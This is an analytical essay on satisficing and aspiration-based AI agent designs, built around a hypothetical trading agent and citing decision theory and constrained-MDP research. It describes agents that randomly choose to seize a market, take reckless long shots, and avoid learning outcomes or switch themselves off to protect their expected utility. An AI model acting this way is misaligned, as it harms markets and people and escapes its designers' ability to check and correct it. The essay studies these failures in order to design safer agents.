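Some bets pass every threshold. The best known is the St Petersburg game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a letter Nicolas Bernoulli wrote in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the average prize, because each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize. If the prizes are in units of utility, the expected utility is infinite. A satisficer with a threshold of 1,000,000 could therefore accept the game, although the player wins that much only if the first 19 tosses all land tails,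 a chance of 1 in 524,288. The agent could even play the game with a probability of one in a billion and follow Ruin the rest of the time, since a billionth of an infinite average is still infinite.

In a variant called the Pasadena game, the prizes alternate between gains and losses, and their average can be any number, depending on the order of addition. The satisficer's test therefore can't determine whether the gamble is good enough.

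### Does the utility function already account for risk?

Many decision theorists would see nothing wrong with accepting Long shot. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their scale of utility out of preferences between gambles. A commenter on Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent* quotes their remark that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". If a 1 in 50,000 chance of some outcome is not worth 20 to someone, then 1,000,000 is the wrong utility for that outcome. On this view, a correct utility function already includes any reluctance to take risks, so an agent that also avoided variance would be counting that reluctance twice.

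Armstrong's post proposed an agent that disregards the most extreme outcomes if their probability is below some tiny ε. Another commenter considered an ε/2 chance of gaining 4/ε in exchange for giving up 1. The chance is worth 2 on average, yet the agent would turn it down. The commenter argued that anyone who approves of that decision must either distrust the agent's probabilities or not really have the values in its utility function. In the second case, the right response is to correct the function.

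*On expected utility, part 2* defends long shots more directly, using the choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who takes the gamble will almost certainly save nobody. One of the essay's arguments starts with an urn of 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Suppose Bob, one of the 1,000, is saved by ball 2 instead. The gamble is worth the same, because the two balls are equally likely to be drawn. The same goes for everyone else, so we can move people one at a time until each ball saves ten. The original gamble is therefore as good as saving ten lives for certain, which is plainly better than saving one.

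A second argument compares the gamble to a series of coin tosses. Suppose someone thinks that saving any number of people for certain is no better than a coin toss that saves either twice as many or nobody. Then saving one person for certain is no better than seven tosses in a row, which give about a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better on both counts. The essay also argues that the people in danger would all want the rescuer to take the gamble. If 1,000 people are drowning and the certain option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of surviving. The gamble raises that to 1%.

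These arguments are persuasive when applied to lives, since saving the thousandth person matters as much as saving the first, and the probabilities in the example are known. Some philosophers still reject the general conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who would both choose one cup of coffee over a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about being sure of some coffee. Expected utility theory has to say that a second cup adds less than the first for both people, although that is true of only one of them.

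For the trading agent, the reply fails for a simpler reason. Its utility function is profit, and nobody derived it from the gambles that the designers would accept. Suppose the designers value each extra unit of profit less than the last, and a profit's value to them is its square root. Steady is then worth √12, or about 3.46, and the threshold of 10 corresponds to about 3.16. Long shot is worth 1,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.02. The designers would never accept it, but their agent would, because it averages profit rather than the square root of profit.

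A written utility function is also least likely to be right about rare, enormous payoffs. Armstrong made a similar point in reply to his critics, saying that people's values are generally solid for everyday events and much more tentative in extreme cases. The designers have seen many days of ordinary trading and have a good idea of what one is worth. But Long shot's entire score comes from multiplying a payoff they have never received by a probability too small for them to have checked. If the true probability were 1 in 120,000 instead of 1 in 50,000, the expected utility would be 8.3 and the bet would fail the test.

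The mixture with Seizure is a worse mistake, because the utility function leaves out the harm. If that harm is 5,000, as in the earlier example, Seizure's true score is −4,000. A 1% chance of it then contributes −40 to the average, and the agent would do better by staying idle all the time. The commenter's advice to correct the function is sound if the designers can follow it, but satisficing was meant for designers who expect to get some of the function wrong.

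### Maximizers gamble too

If the two seizure policies were unavailable, a maximizer with the same utility function would choose Long shot, because its expected utility is 20 and Steady's is 12. The satisficer could choose either. Maximizers can therefore gamble on improbable jackpots too, and in this case only the maximizer is certain to do so.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give an extreme example in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Every exchange multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximizes that number always accepts. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than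 1 in 10²¹.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough prize above the sure payoff. They show that maximizing expected value is reckless exactly when there is no upper limit to how valuable a payoff can be. An upper limit blocks the worst gambles. If no prize is worth more than 1,000 times the sure payoff, no chance below 1 in 1,000 is worth taking instead. But near the limit, the theory rejects an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff if it comes with a tiny drop in probability. They prove that any theory has one of these two faults, unless it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

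An upper limit on utility protects a maximizer from reckless gambles much better than it protects a satisficer. Suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1,000 and that the agent can have 500 for certain. A maximizer will accept an all-or-nothing gamble only if the chance of winning is at least 50%, because otherwise the sure 500 has the higher expected utility. A satisficer with a threshold of 10 may accept a 1% chance of winning 1,000. In general, if the sure option has utility s and the highest possible utility is M, a maximizer needs a chance of at least s/M, which rises as the sure option improves. A satisficer with threshold c needs a chance of only c/M, however good the sure option is.

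The trading agent could end up in this position without any change to its rule. Suppose it becomes better at ordinary trading, so that Steady is worth 25 for certain. With the seizures still unavailable, a maximizer would stop betting and trade. The satisficer may keep choosing Long shot, because its expected utility of 20 is still above the threshold of 10. The argument that utility already accounts for risk doesn't justify this choice, because the bet is worth 5 less than trading even if every number in the utility function is correct. The 1% mixture of Seizure and Idle was also a bad choice from the start, because its expected utility of 10 is below the 12 that Steady offered for certain.

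## Why does the choice depend on how the options are described?

A satisficer with a threshold of 10 treats Steady's 12 and Seizure's 1,000 alike, because both exceed it. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of a guest who wants a hotel room for less than $150. The limit rules out more expensive rooms, but it gives the guest no reason to prefer a room at $1 to one at $100 or $149. Thorstad calls this a "threshold sensitivity to quantity".

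A satisficer ignores differences in expected utility among the policies that meet its threshold, whereas a maximizer would use them to choose. The satisficer's choice can therefore depend on features of the description that don't affect how good the policies are, such as how many times a policy is listed, which policy comes first, or where the utility scale has its zero.

The dependence on description follows from the satisficing rule itself, so even an agent that never made a mistake in reasoning would show it. This differs from what psychologists call a framing effect, in which wording sways people, as when patients react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate.

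### Listing an option more than once

If the trading agent chooses uniformly at random between Steady and Seizure, it seizes the market half the time. If a programmer instead lists Seizure as nine policies that differ only in the broker used for the first trade, nine of the ten options are seizures, and the probability of a seizure rises to 90%. If the programmer lists Seizure once and Steady as 99 policies that differ only in the minute trading starts, the probability falls to 1%. The market, the utility function and the threshold are the same in all three cases.

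Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to its rival. Someone then argues for treating the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If 26% of the group put one floor first and 26% the other, the rival wins a vote that counts only first choices, with 48%. Splitting an option hurts it in this vote but helps it in a random draw, so a trivial distinction can change the result under either method.

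The problem also arises when developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a program fits a numerical reward to each answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that near-duplicate answers can distort these rewards, because the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others in the dataset. If an answer beats one rival 90% of the time and another 30%, its average is 60%. If the dataset contains three copies of the weaker rival, the average rises to 75%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

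The proposed repair gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, so near-duplicates provably have little effect on the learned rewards. In a test that used language models in place of human annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the output of the standard method significantly more than that of the weighted one.

The designers of the trading agent could do something similar and give each of the nine seizures a ninth of a share, but they would need a way to measure similarity. One obvious measure, comparing policies by their profits, fails badly because it treats Steady and Seize-and-discard as perfect duplicates, since both yield 12 for certain. Procaccia and colleagues also require that all the annotators value two clones similarly. Under that requirement, these two policies would not count as clones, because people would notice the harm. But designers who could measure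 that harm reliably could have put it in the utility function.

### Choosing from a range

An agent can't count entries when the options form a continuous range. Any mixture of Seizure and Idle passes at c = 10 if the probability of Seizure, p, is at least 1%. An agent that draws p uniformly between 1% and 100% seizes the market with an average probability of 50.5%.

It could equally draw p uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1% to 10% is as long as the step from 10% to 100%. The density of p is then 1/(p ln 100), and the average is

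(1 − 0.01)/ln 100 ≈ 21.5%.

Both agents choose at random from the same set of mixtures, but one treats every extra percentage point alike, while the other treats every doubling alike. U and c provide no basis for preferring either scale.

Philosophers know this difficulty from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, applies it to a colour we know nothing about. If equal intervals of wavelength are equally likely, light between 400 and 500 nanometres is as likely as light between 600 and 700. But the first interval is 150 terahertz wide in frequency and the second about 70, so if equal intervals of frequency are equally likely, the first is more than twice as likely as the second.

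One suggested escape is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible and apply indifference only there. Norton replies that a continuous spectrum has no finest division, since any interval can be halved again. Counting an AI agent's possible programs gives more probability to plans that leave more irrelevant details open, even though the agent might seem to have a finest division because a digital computer can run only finitely many different programs of a given length. If Steady leaves ten yes-or-no details open and Seizure leaves twenty, Steady has 1,024 versions and Seizure has 1,048,576, so a uniform draw picks Seizure 99.9% of the time. A day of ordinary trading might well leave more details open than a seizure does, which would make Steady more likely for an equally poor reason. Turner's counting argument, which he also develops in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial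 Intelligence* (2022), likewise depends on how outcomes are divided.

Norton discusses what to believe, where two uniform distributions contradict each other. The trading agent's designers face no such contradiction because they can pick a scale, but the scale they pick determines how often the agent seizes the market.

Some facts about the acceptable set don't depend on the scale. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, an introduction to the research project SatisfIA, treats policies as points in a high-dimensional space. Policies that maximize something typically have zero volume in that space, while those whose expected total falls in a target interval have positive volume. Smoothly changing the scale can't reduce a positive volume to zero, so the freedom that Heitzig hopes to use for safety remains after such a change. But the dangerous share of it does depend on the scale.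 Mixtures that seize the market more than half the time take up about 50% of the range from 1% to 100% on the ordinary scale and about 15% on the logarithmic one.

### The first acceptable option

An agent that takes the first acceptable policy it finds doesn't need to count anything, but its choice depends on the order of its list. If the list runs Idle, Seizure, Steady, the agent seizes the market, but if someone swaps the last two, it trades normally.

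*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) studies rules that pick one item from an ordered list. In its version of Simon's satisficing, a decision maker who finds nothing good enough takes the last item, so the fallback also depends on order. A trading agent that used this rule with an impossible threshold of 2,000 would take whichever action was listed last.

The rule is still consistent in two other ways. Removing an item that the decision maker did not choose never changes the choice. Splitting the list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant prove that these two properties are equivalent. They also prove that any rule with these properties behaves as if it ranked the items, allowing ties, and settled a tie at the top by taking either the first or the last of the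 tied items. A satisficer in effect maximizes a utility function with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, so almost every decision it makes involves a tie.

If the list is shuffled before each search, the choice no longer depends on the order of the options, but it again depends on how many times each one is listed. If the list includes Steady once and Seizure nine times, a seizure comes first 90% of the time.

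A later paper, *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008), defines a frame as observable information that affects a choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Examples include the order of a list, a default option and the number of advertisements for each product. Someone who watched a satisficer choose from lists in many different orders might conclude that the satisficer was indifferent among all the satisfactory items. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating this as real indifference, because a planner who controlled the order would want to put the better items earlier. The trading agent's designers are in the planner's position. They care a great deal whether Steady or Seizure comes first, even though the test does not distinguish between the two.

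Control over the order of options can be valuable. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, recalls a 1981 internal study in which American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time, and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. The airline owned the leading booking system. After smaller airlines alleged that American and United were manipulating the order of flights, the US government regulated the display.

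Salant also shows why this dependence is hard to avoid with a simple rule. He models a decision maker as a machine that reads a list one item at a time, and he measures a rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs. A maximizer has to remember the best item so far, so it needs nearly as many states as there are possible items, while a satisficer only has to keep track of whether a satisfactory item has appeared. Salant proves that every rule that needs fewer states than maximization depends on the order of the list.

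Designers can therefore make a satisficer independent of order, but it then loses its memory advantage. For example, an agent could read the whole list and take the acceptable policy with the lowest expected utility. It would have to remember the lowest acceptable score so far, just as a maximizer remembers the highest. It would also need a tie-breaker, because Steady and Seize-and-discard both score 12. The measure counts only memory, though, and predicting what each policy will do may be the hard part for a powerful AI.

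### Where the scale starts

Duplicates and order affect which acceptable policy the agent picks, while the zero point of the scale affects which policies are acceptable.

Suppose the trading agent starts with 500 in the bank and its threshold is 10. Idle fails if utility is profit, because it scores 0, but passes if utility is total wealth, because it scores 500. Under total wealth, even a policy that loses 490 for certain passes, with a score of 10. The two utility functions always differ by exactly 500, so they rank all policies identically.

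Changing the unit can also change which options pass. If the designers measure profit in thousands and leave the threshold at 10, Steady scores 0.012, Seizure scores 1, and nothing passes. In general, if they replace U with aU + b, where a is positive, they must replace c with ac + b to keep the same acceptable set, just as a thermostat setting of 10 in Celsius becomes 50 in Fahrenheit. Expected utility theory treats U and aU + b as descriptions of the same preferences, so a threshold of 10 has no definite meaning until the designers fix both the zero and the unit.

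Learned rewards make the problem worse. In the standard model that Procaccia and colleagues analyse, a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show where zero is. The usual fitting method adds a penalty on the sum of the squared rewards, which settles the matter by making the rewards in the dataset average zero. The zero point then depends on which answers the developers happened to include. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and someone adds a terrible answer 6 below the worst. If the gaps between rewards stay the same, the four rewards become 4, 2, 0 and −6. The middle answer has risen from 0 to 2 and now passes a threshold of 1, although it is no better than before.

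The designers could instead define the threshold relative to the available options. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2014) distinguishes absolute-level satisficing, where an outcome must be above a fixed level of goodness, from comparative satisficing, where it must be reasonably close to the best the agent could achieve. If an option must score within 50 units of the best, moving the scale's zero point doesn't affect which options qualify, but changing its unit can. Neither change matters if the threshold is halfway between the worst and best available scores.

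But a comparative threshold depends on the list of options. If Idle and Steady are the only policies, the halfway point is 6, and Steady passes. Adding Seizure raises the halfway point to 500, and only Seizure passes. Steady would then pass only if the threshold were at most 1.2% of the way from Idle to Seizure. A threshold tied to the best option therefore rises with the most extreme policy the agent can find.

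### Why maximizers are mostly immune

The table compares a maximizer with two satisficers that choose among Idle, Steady and Seizure, listed in that order. The threshold is 10 in every row.

| Change to the description | Maximizer | First-found satisficer | Uniformly random satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seizure | Steady | Seizure 50% of the time |
| Nine entries for Seizure | Seizure | Steady | Seizure 90% of the time |
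| List reversed | Seizure | Seizure | Seizure 50% of the time |
| 500 added to every utility | Seizure | Idle | Seizure 33% of the time |
| Utilities in thousands | Seizure | Nothing passes | Nothing passes |

The maximizer compares policies only with each other, so adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which policy comes out on top. Copying or reordering policies can affect its choice only when different policies tie for the highest score. Replacing profit with its square root, as in the earlier example, can still change the choice because it alters the relative value of gambles.

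A stable choice can still be unsafe, as the maximizer seizes the market in every row. The satisficer's sensitivity to the list is a different fault, because its designers can test it thoroughly with one list and still not know what it will do after someone edits the list.

### Null actions, fixed orders and base distributions

Designers can fix the zero point by naming a null action and measuring every policy against it. In an example from *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, an agent that wants apples can go to the market or take the null action of staying at home all day. For the trading agent, Idle is the natural null action, and measuring against it gives the same answer whether the designers count profit or wealth.

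It is not always obvious what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the agent holds shares bought with borrowed money and will lose 300 if it leaves them alone. Measured against that loss, a policy that loses 290 scores 10 and passes a threshold of 10. The designers might prefer to treat ordinary trading as the null action, but then Steady would score 0, Long shot 8 and Seizure 988, so only Seizure would pass.

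A null action fixes the zero but leaves the unit arbitrary. Rubinstein and Salant avoid both problems by using an item as the threshold instead of a number. The trading agent could likewise accept any policy with at least the expected utility of some reference policy, and changing the zero or unit would not affect which policies it accepts. In *A simple satisficing model*, Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus consider a car buyer whose threshold is the car they already own. This buyer would take the first affordable car that was any better. Sandorf and colleagues think this is unlikely and expect people to have separate minimum standards, such as an engine size. The designers of an agent would still have to decide which policy is good enough to serve as the reference.

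A fixed order makes the first-found rule predictable if the agent evaluates each policy correctly. Sandorf and colleagues model people whose judgements contain random error, so that an option with utility v passes a threshold τ with probability 1/(1 + e^(τ − v)). The chance of choosing an option is the chance that it passes multiplied by the chance that every option before it failed. For the trading agent, the formula gives Steady an 88% chance of passing and Seizure almost 100%. Even with Steady listed first, the agent would wrongly reject it 12% of the time and move on to Seizure. If Seizure were listed first, the agent would almost never reach Steady. Listing safe policies first therefore helps, but designers can do this only if they already know which policies are safe.

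Designers can handle duplicates with a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to kinds of behaviour before anyone writes the list. Suppose it gives Idle 50%, Steady 49%, Long shot 0.9%, and Seizure and Seize-and-discard 0.05% each. If the agent draws from this distribution until it gets a policy that passes, it seizes the market with probability 0.1/50, or 0.2%. Listing Seizure as nine variants divides its 0.05% among them and leaves the total unchanged. A base distribution also determines which scale to use for mixtures, because it assigns a probability to each range of p.

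Whether or not a base distribution can limit the harm an agent does, the result depends on how accurate those probabilities are. The designers could estimate the probabilities of Idle and Steady from records of human traders. Those records probably contain no seizure of the whole market, so the 0.05% would be a guess. If the right figure were 0.5% for each of the two seizures, with the increase taken from Idle's share, the agent would seize the market about 2% of the time instead of 0.2%.

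## Does it matter whether the threshold applies to each step or to the whole plan?

The trading agent can apply its threshold of 10 once, to its whole policy before it acts, or again each time it learns something. The choice makes no difference for a maximizer, because if a policy has the highest expected utility at the start, the rest of it is also the best course available in every situation the agent may reach. Control theorists call this Bellman's principle and treat it almost as an axiom, as Chong, Miller and Adaska note in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The principle can fail when there is a limit on an average, as Moshe Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996).

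### Before and after the draw

The mixture of 1% Seizure and 99% Idle has an expected utility of 10 before the agent draws its random number. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the agent draws Idle, and the expected utility of continuing drops to 0. The policy then no longer meets the threshold, even though Idle was the likely draw.

A policy's expected utility before a piece of news is the average of its expected utilities after the news, weighted by how likely each version of the news is. So if a policy sits exactly at the threshold and the news could raise its expected utility, the news could also push it below the threshold.

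If the draw comes up Idle, an agent that tests only once stays idle. An agent that tests again has to choose something else, and it may choose the same mixture, which again has an expected utility of 10. Redrawing whenever Idle comes up is far more dangerous than testing once. The probability that the agent has seized the market reaches 50% after 69 draws and 99% after 459, although it approved only a 1% chance of a seizure at each draw.

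In Haviv's example, as Chong and colleagues describe it, the average share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. The process has a 50% chance of entering a branch where the agent has no decision to make and spends 20% of its time in bad states. On the other branch, the agent can earn $20 a step with 10% bad time, or $10 a step with less. Taking the $20 would make the overall average (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent has to take the $10. An agent that started on the second branch could take the $20, because 10% is within the limit. The first agent can't, even once it knows it is on the second branch, because its average still includes the first.

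The opposite distortion can also occur. Chong and colleagues imagine a lottery player who limits the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best policy under this limit is to squander any winnings, because losing is so much more likely that what happens after a win barely affects the average.

The trading agent has the same freedom. Suppose it follows Steady except when some rare event occurs. If the event has a probability of 1%, Steady contributes 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 to the average, and the policy still passes if the agent loses 188 whenever the event occurs. If the probability is 0.1%, the agent may lose 1,988. The mixing formula is the same, with an outside event replacing the agent's own random number. A test applied once, at the start, therefore puts almost no limit on what an agent does in rare situations, which its designers have had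 the least chance to observe.

### Past gains and losses

If the agent applies the threshold again at each step, we also have to decide whether its earlier gains count toward it. Suppose the agent trades for two rounds with a target of 20, and in the first round it takes a bet that pays 40 or nothing with equal probability.

| How the agent applies the test | Second round after winning 40 | Second round after winning nothing |
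|---|---|---|
| Once, to the whole plan | Any result, if the two cases average at least 0 | Any result, if the two cases average at least 0 |
| Again, counting past profit | May lose up to 20 | Must make at least 20 |
| Again, counting future profit only, with a threshold of 10 | Must make at least 10 | Must make at least 10 |

If past profit counts, an agent that wins 40 in the first round can lose 20 in the second and still finish on target. If it wins nothing, it needs an expected 20 from the second round alone. Steady offers only 12, so ordinary trading no longer meets the threshold. Long shot, which offers exactly 20, does, and so does Seizure. The slack after a win is wasteful, but the shortfall after winning nothing is worse because it rules out the safe policy.

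Counting only the future removes both effects. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a version of this rule for costs, in which the expected future cost must stay within a limit after every history the agent might reach. They object to the usual single test at the start because low early costs can offset high later ones, and low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones in the average. In one of their motivating cases, a robot arrives in a crowded area, and its designers want the risk of a collision from that point on to be acceptable, regardless of the average risk at deployment.

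If the limit is tested only once, at the start, an agent can get the best possible result without remembering how it reached its current situation. Gan and Mandal show that it may need that memory under the stricter rule, which applies the limit after every history. In their example, a process starts in one of two places with equal probability and then always moves to the same third place, where the agent can take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting place and 1 from the second. An agent that can't remember where it started must always refuse the reward, but one that remembers can take it whenever it started in the second place.

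Keeping a running total within a limit also requires memory. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 1, where one action uses none of the budget, another uses all of it, and both lead to the same state. A risky next step is allowed after the first action but forbidden after the second, so a rule based only on the current state can't get both cases right.

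Designers could go further and require the total to reach the threshold however events turn out. Haviv favoured a requirement of this kind, which is close to Simon's original procedure. But Chong and colleagues point out that it would rule out every policy in Haviv's own example, since there is a 50% chance that the process spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. The result would be worse for the trading agent, because if Steady had one chance in 1,000 of ending at 0, it would fail and only the two policies that seize the market would pass. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what a decision can affect, which handles Haviv's case because nobody chose the bad branch. It doesn't help the trading agent, which chooses between Steady's small risk and Seizure's certainty.

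### Reasons not to look

A plain satisficer looks for a policy that meets its threshold now, and the rule doesn't require it to keep meeting the threshold later. Stuart Armstrong tried to design an agent that would keep satisficing over time but couldn't get it to work. He noted that if the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or switch itself off once it reaches the required level. It then receives no further information, so its expected utility never falls.

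For example, the paperclip maker in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* stops once it is 90% sure it has made ten clips. Suppose the other 10% is the chance that it has made none. Its expected utility is then 9, which is its target. Counting the clips would change that to either 10 or 0, so an agent with a standing requirement to meet the target has a reason never to count.

The trading agent has the strongest incentive to avoid learning the result when it chooses Long shot. After it places the bet, its expected utility stays at 20 until it checks the result, and then almost always drops to 0.

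Armstrong also considered agents that have to keep an expectation within a range, and compared them to someone who wants to believe a claim with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a videotape would settle whether the claim is true. If the person's belief is already in the range, they should avoid watching the tape. If it is 0.3, watching won't help, because their belief would move to 0 or 1. But they could have someone incompetent watch the tape and give a vague account of it. The person can't expect evidence to raise or lower their belief on average, but they can choose how the possible shifts are spread out. The vague account might, for instance, have a 20% chance of leaving their belief at 0.5, inside the range, and an 80% chance of leaving it at 0.25, which keeps the average at 0.3.

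A maximizer has no such motive, because free information can't make it worse off in expectation. It could always ignore what it learned and do what it had planned. The satisficer has the motive because it tries to protect its own estimate. One of Armstrong's readers wondered whether an agent that shuts itself down might be a useful kind of self-limiting AI. It might be if the agent had done something harmless first, but shutting down after placing Long shot wouldn't cancel the bet or stop any subagents the agent had built.

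### Three actions, one removed

Armstrong's most striking example of a gap between the plan and its steps also uses a range. An agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, with equal probability for each, and the agent must choose between the other two. Its expected utility, calculated before the removal, must lie between 4 and 6.

There are three possible pairs and two choices from each, so the agent has 2³ = 8 deterministic policies.

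| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected utility | Between 4 and 6? | At least 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | No | No |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | No | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | No | No |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | No | Yes |

Only two policies meet the requirement, and both choose in a cycle. One picks 5 over 0, 10 over 5, and 0 over 10, and the other does the reverse. No ranking of the three actions could produce either pattern, so neither agent is maximizing anything over them. All six policies that follow a ranking miss the range.

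The oddity disappears if the agent can randomize or wait. Choosing at random from every pair also gives an average of 5. An agent that first learns which action is gone can take 5 whenever it is there and toss a coin between 0 and 10 when it isn't, which gives an expected utility of 5 in every case. But Armstrong notes that this depends on the numbers. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, the circular policies still average 5 and are still the only deterministic ones that qualify. An agent that waits and is left with 0 and 4 can't get an expected utility above 4, even by randomizing, so it has no acceptable choice and would have done better to commit to a plan in advance.

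These results depend on the upper limit. With a lower threshold of 4 and no upper limit, five of the eight policies pass, including the one that always takes the better action. An ordinary satisficer can therefore make circular choices but doesn't have to.

### Carrying the target forward

Jobst Heitzig's project, SatisfIA, deals with these conflicts by letting the target change as the agent acts. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the basic method. Unlike a satisficer, the agent is given a target that its expected total should *equal*, so an expected total above the target also counts as a miss. The total can be of any measurable quantity, such as apples bought or profit made.

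Before it starts, the agent works backwards from the end of the task and calculates, for every state and every action, the lowest and highest expected totals still attainable. It then repeats six steps:

1. Give each available action a target. This is the current target if it lies within the action's attainable range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick two actions, one whose target is at or below the current target (the under-achiever) and one whose target is at or above it (the over-achiever).
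3. Calculate the probability p of the over-achiever that makes the two targets average out to the current one: p = (current − under)/(over − under).
4. Choose between the two actions with those probabilities.
5. Carry out the chosen action and see what state results.
6. Find how far up its range the action's target was, as a fraction λ. The new state's target is the point the same fraction of the way up the new state's range.

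In the worked example, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to a market, take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The average number of apples it can get is therefore anywhere from 3 to 6 if it walks, 2 to 4 if it takes the bus, and 0 if it stays at home.

Suppose the agent's two chosen actions are taking the bus and staying at home. The bus can deliver 2.5 exactly, so p = 1 and the agent takes the bus. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so λ = 1/4. If the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. If it doesn't, the new target is 0. The new targets average 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required. At the market, the agent buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4, which averages 3.75.

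An agent with a fixed target of 2.5 could not meet it after missing the market, since it could no longer get any apples. Here, the target has fallen to 0 along with the agent's prospects. Whatever the agent observes, Step 6 produces a target that is attainable in the new state, so the agent has nothing to gain by not looking at the clock.

The method also stops a lucky early win from lowering the agent's later target. Suppose the agent has a target of 20 over two rounds, the first round is the bet that pays 40 or nothing, and the second can bring anything from −20 to 12. The bet pays 20 on average, so the expected total ranges from 20 − 20 = 0 to 20 + 12 = 32, and the target is 20/32 of the way up that range. The same fraction of the way from −20 to 12 is 0, so the agent aims for 0 in the second round whether it won or lost the first. The calculation uses the average the agent expected when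 it placed the bet, not its actual winnings. A win of 40 therefore no longer permits it to aim for a loss of 20, and winning nothing no longer requires it to gain 20 more.

Other researchers have reached similar solutions for limits on cost and risk. Chong and colleagues show that a policy that is best under an initial limit remains best later if the limit is adjusted for the "residual slackness" on each branch. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, have the agent treat its current limit as part of the state and update it after each step. Gan and Mandal's agent carries forward a target reward and a target cost, which are all it needs to know about the past. With these targets, it can work out a nearly optimal action in polynomial time, whereas finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, which means that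 probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

### What the guarantee covers

Heitzig's project proves that the expected total equals the initial target if that target is attainable and the agent's model predicts the effects of its actions correctly. The proof assumes a finite task in which no state recurs, and it works backwards from the end of the task. At each choice, the probability p is set so that the two actions' targets average to the current target. After each action, the gain plus the new target averages to the action's target, because moving a fixed fraction of the way up every range is a linear operation.

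The guarantee fails in proportion to the errors in the agent's model. If the bus arrives in time in only half of cases, the agent will average 0.5 × 3.75, or about 1.9 apples, without noticing a fault in its reasoning. SatisfIA accepts that no real agent will have a perfect model, but assumes a good one for now to settle how the agent should decide before turning to how it should learn.

The more serious limit is that the theorem covers only the expectation. The project itself describes a much cruder way to achieve the same expectation, which is to follow the maximizing policy for the whole task with some fixed probability and the minimizing policy otherwise. With a target of 2.5 apples, the agent would get six apples with probability 5/12 and none with probability 7/12. If an agent used this method to restore the climate, with average temperature as its measure, it might choose at random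 between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Even the careful algorithm doesn't determine how much the outcome varies. If the agent pairs walking with staying at home, it gets three apples with probability 5/6 and none otherwise, a variance of 1.25. The bus plan and the crude lottery have the same average of 2.5 apples, but their variances are 4.25 and 8.75. These differences even out over time for a household that buys apples every week, but not for an event that can happen only once, such as a seizure of the market.

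Carrying the target forward also doesn't rule out the mixture of 1% Seizure and 99% Idle. With a target of 10, the agent may pick Idle as its under-achiever and Seizure as its over-achiever, which gives p = 1%. If it draws Idle, its new target is 0 and it stays idle. The agent no longer redraws until it seizes the market, which is a real improvement, but it still sticks to its plan even when the plan is reckless.

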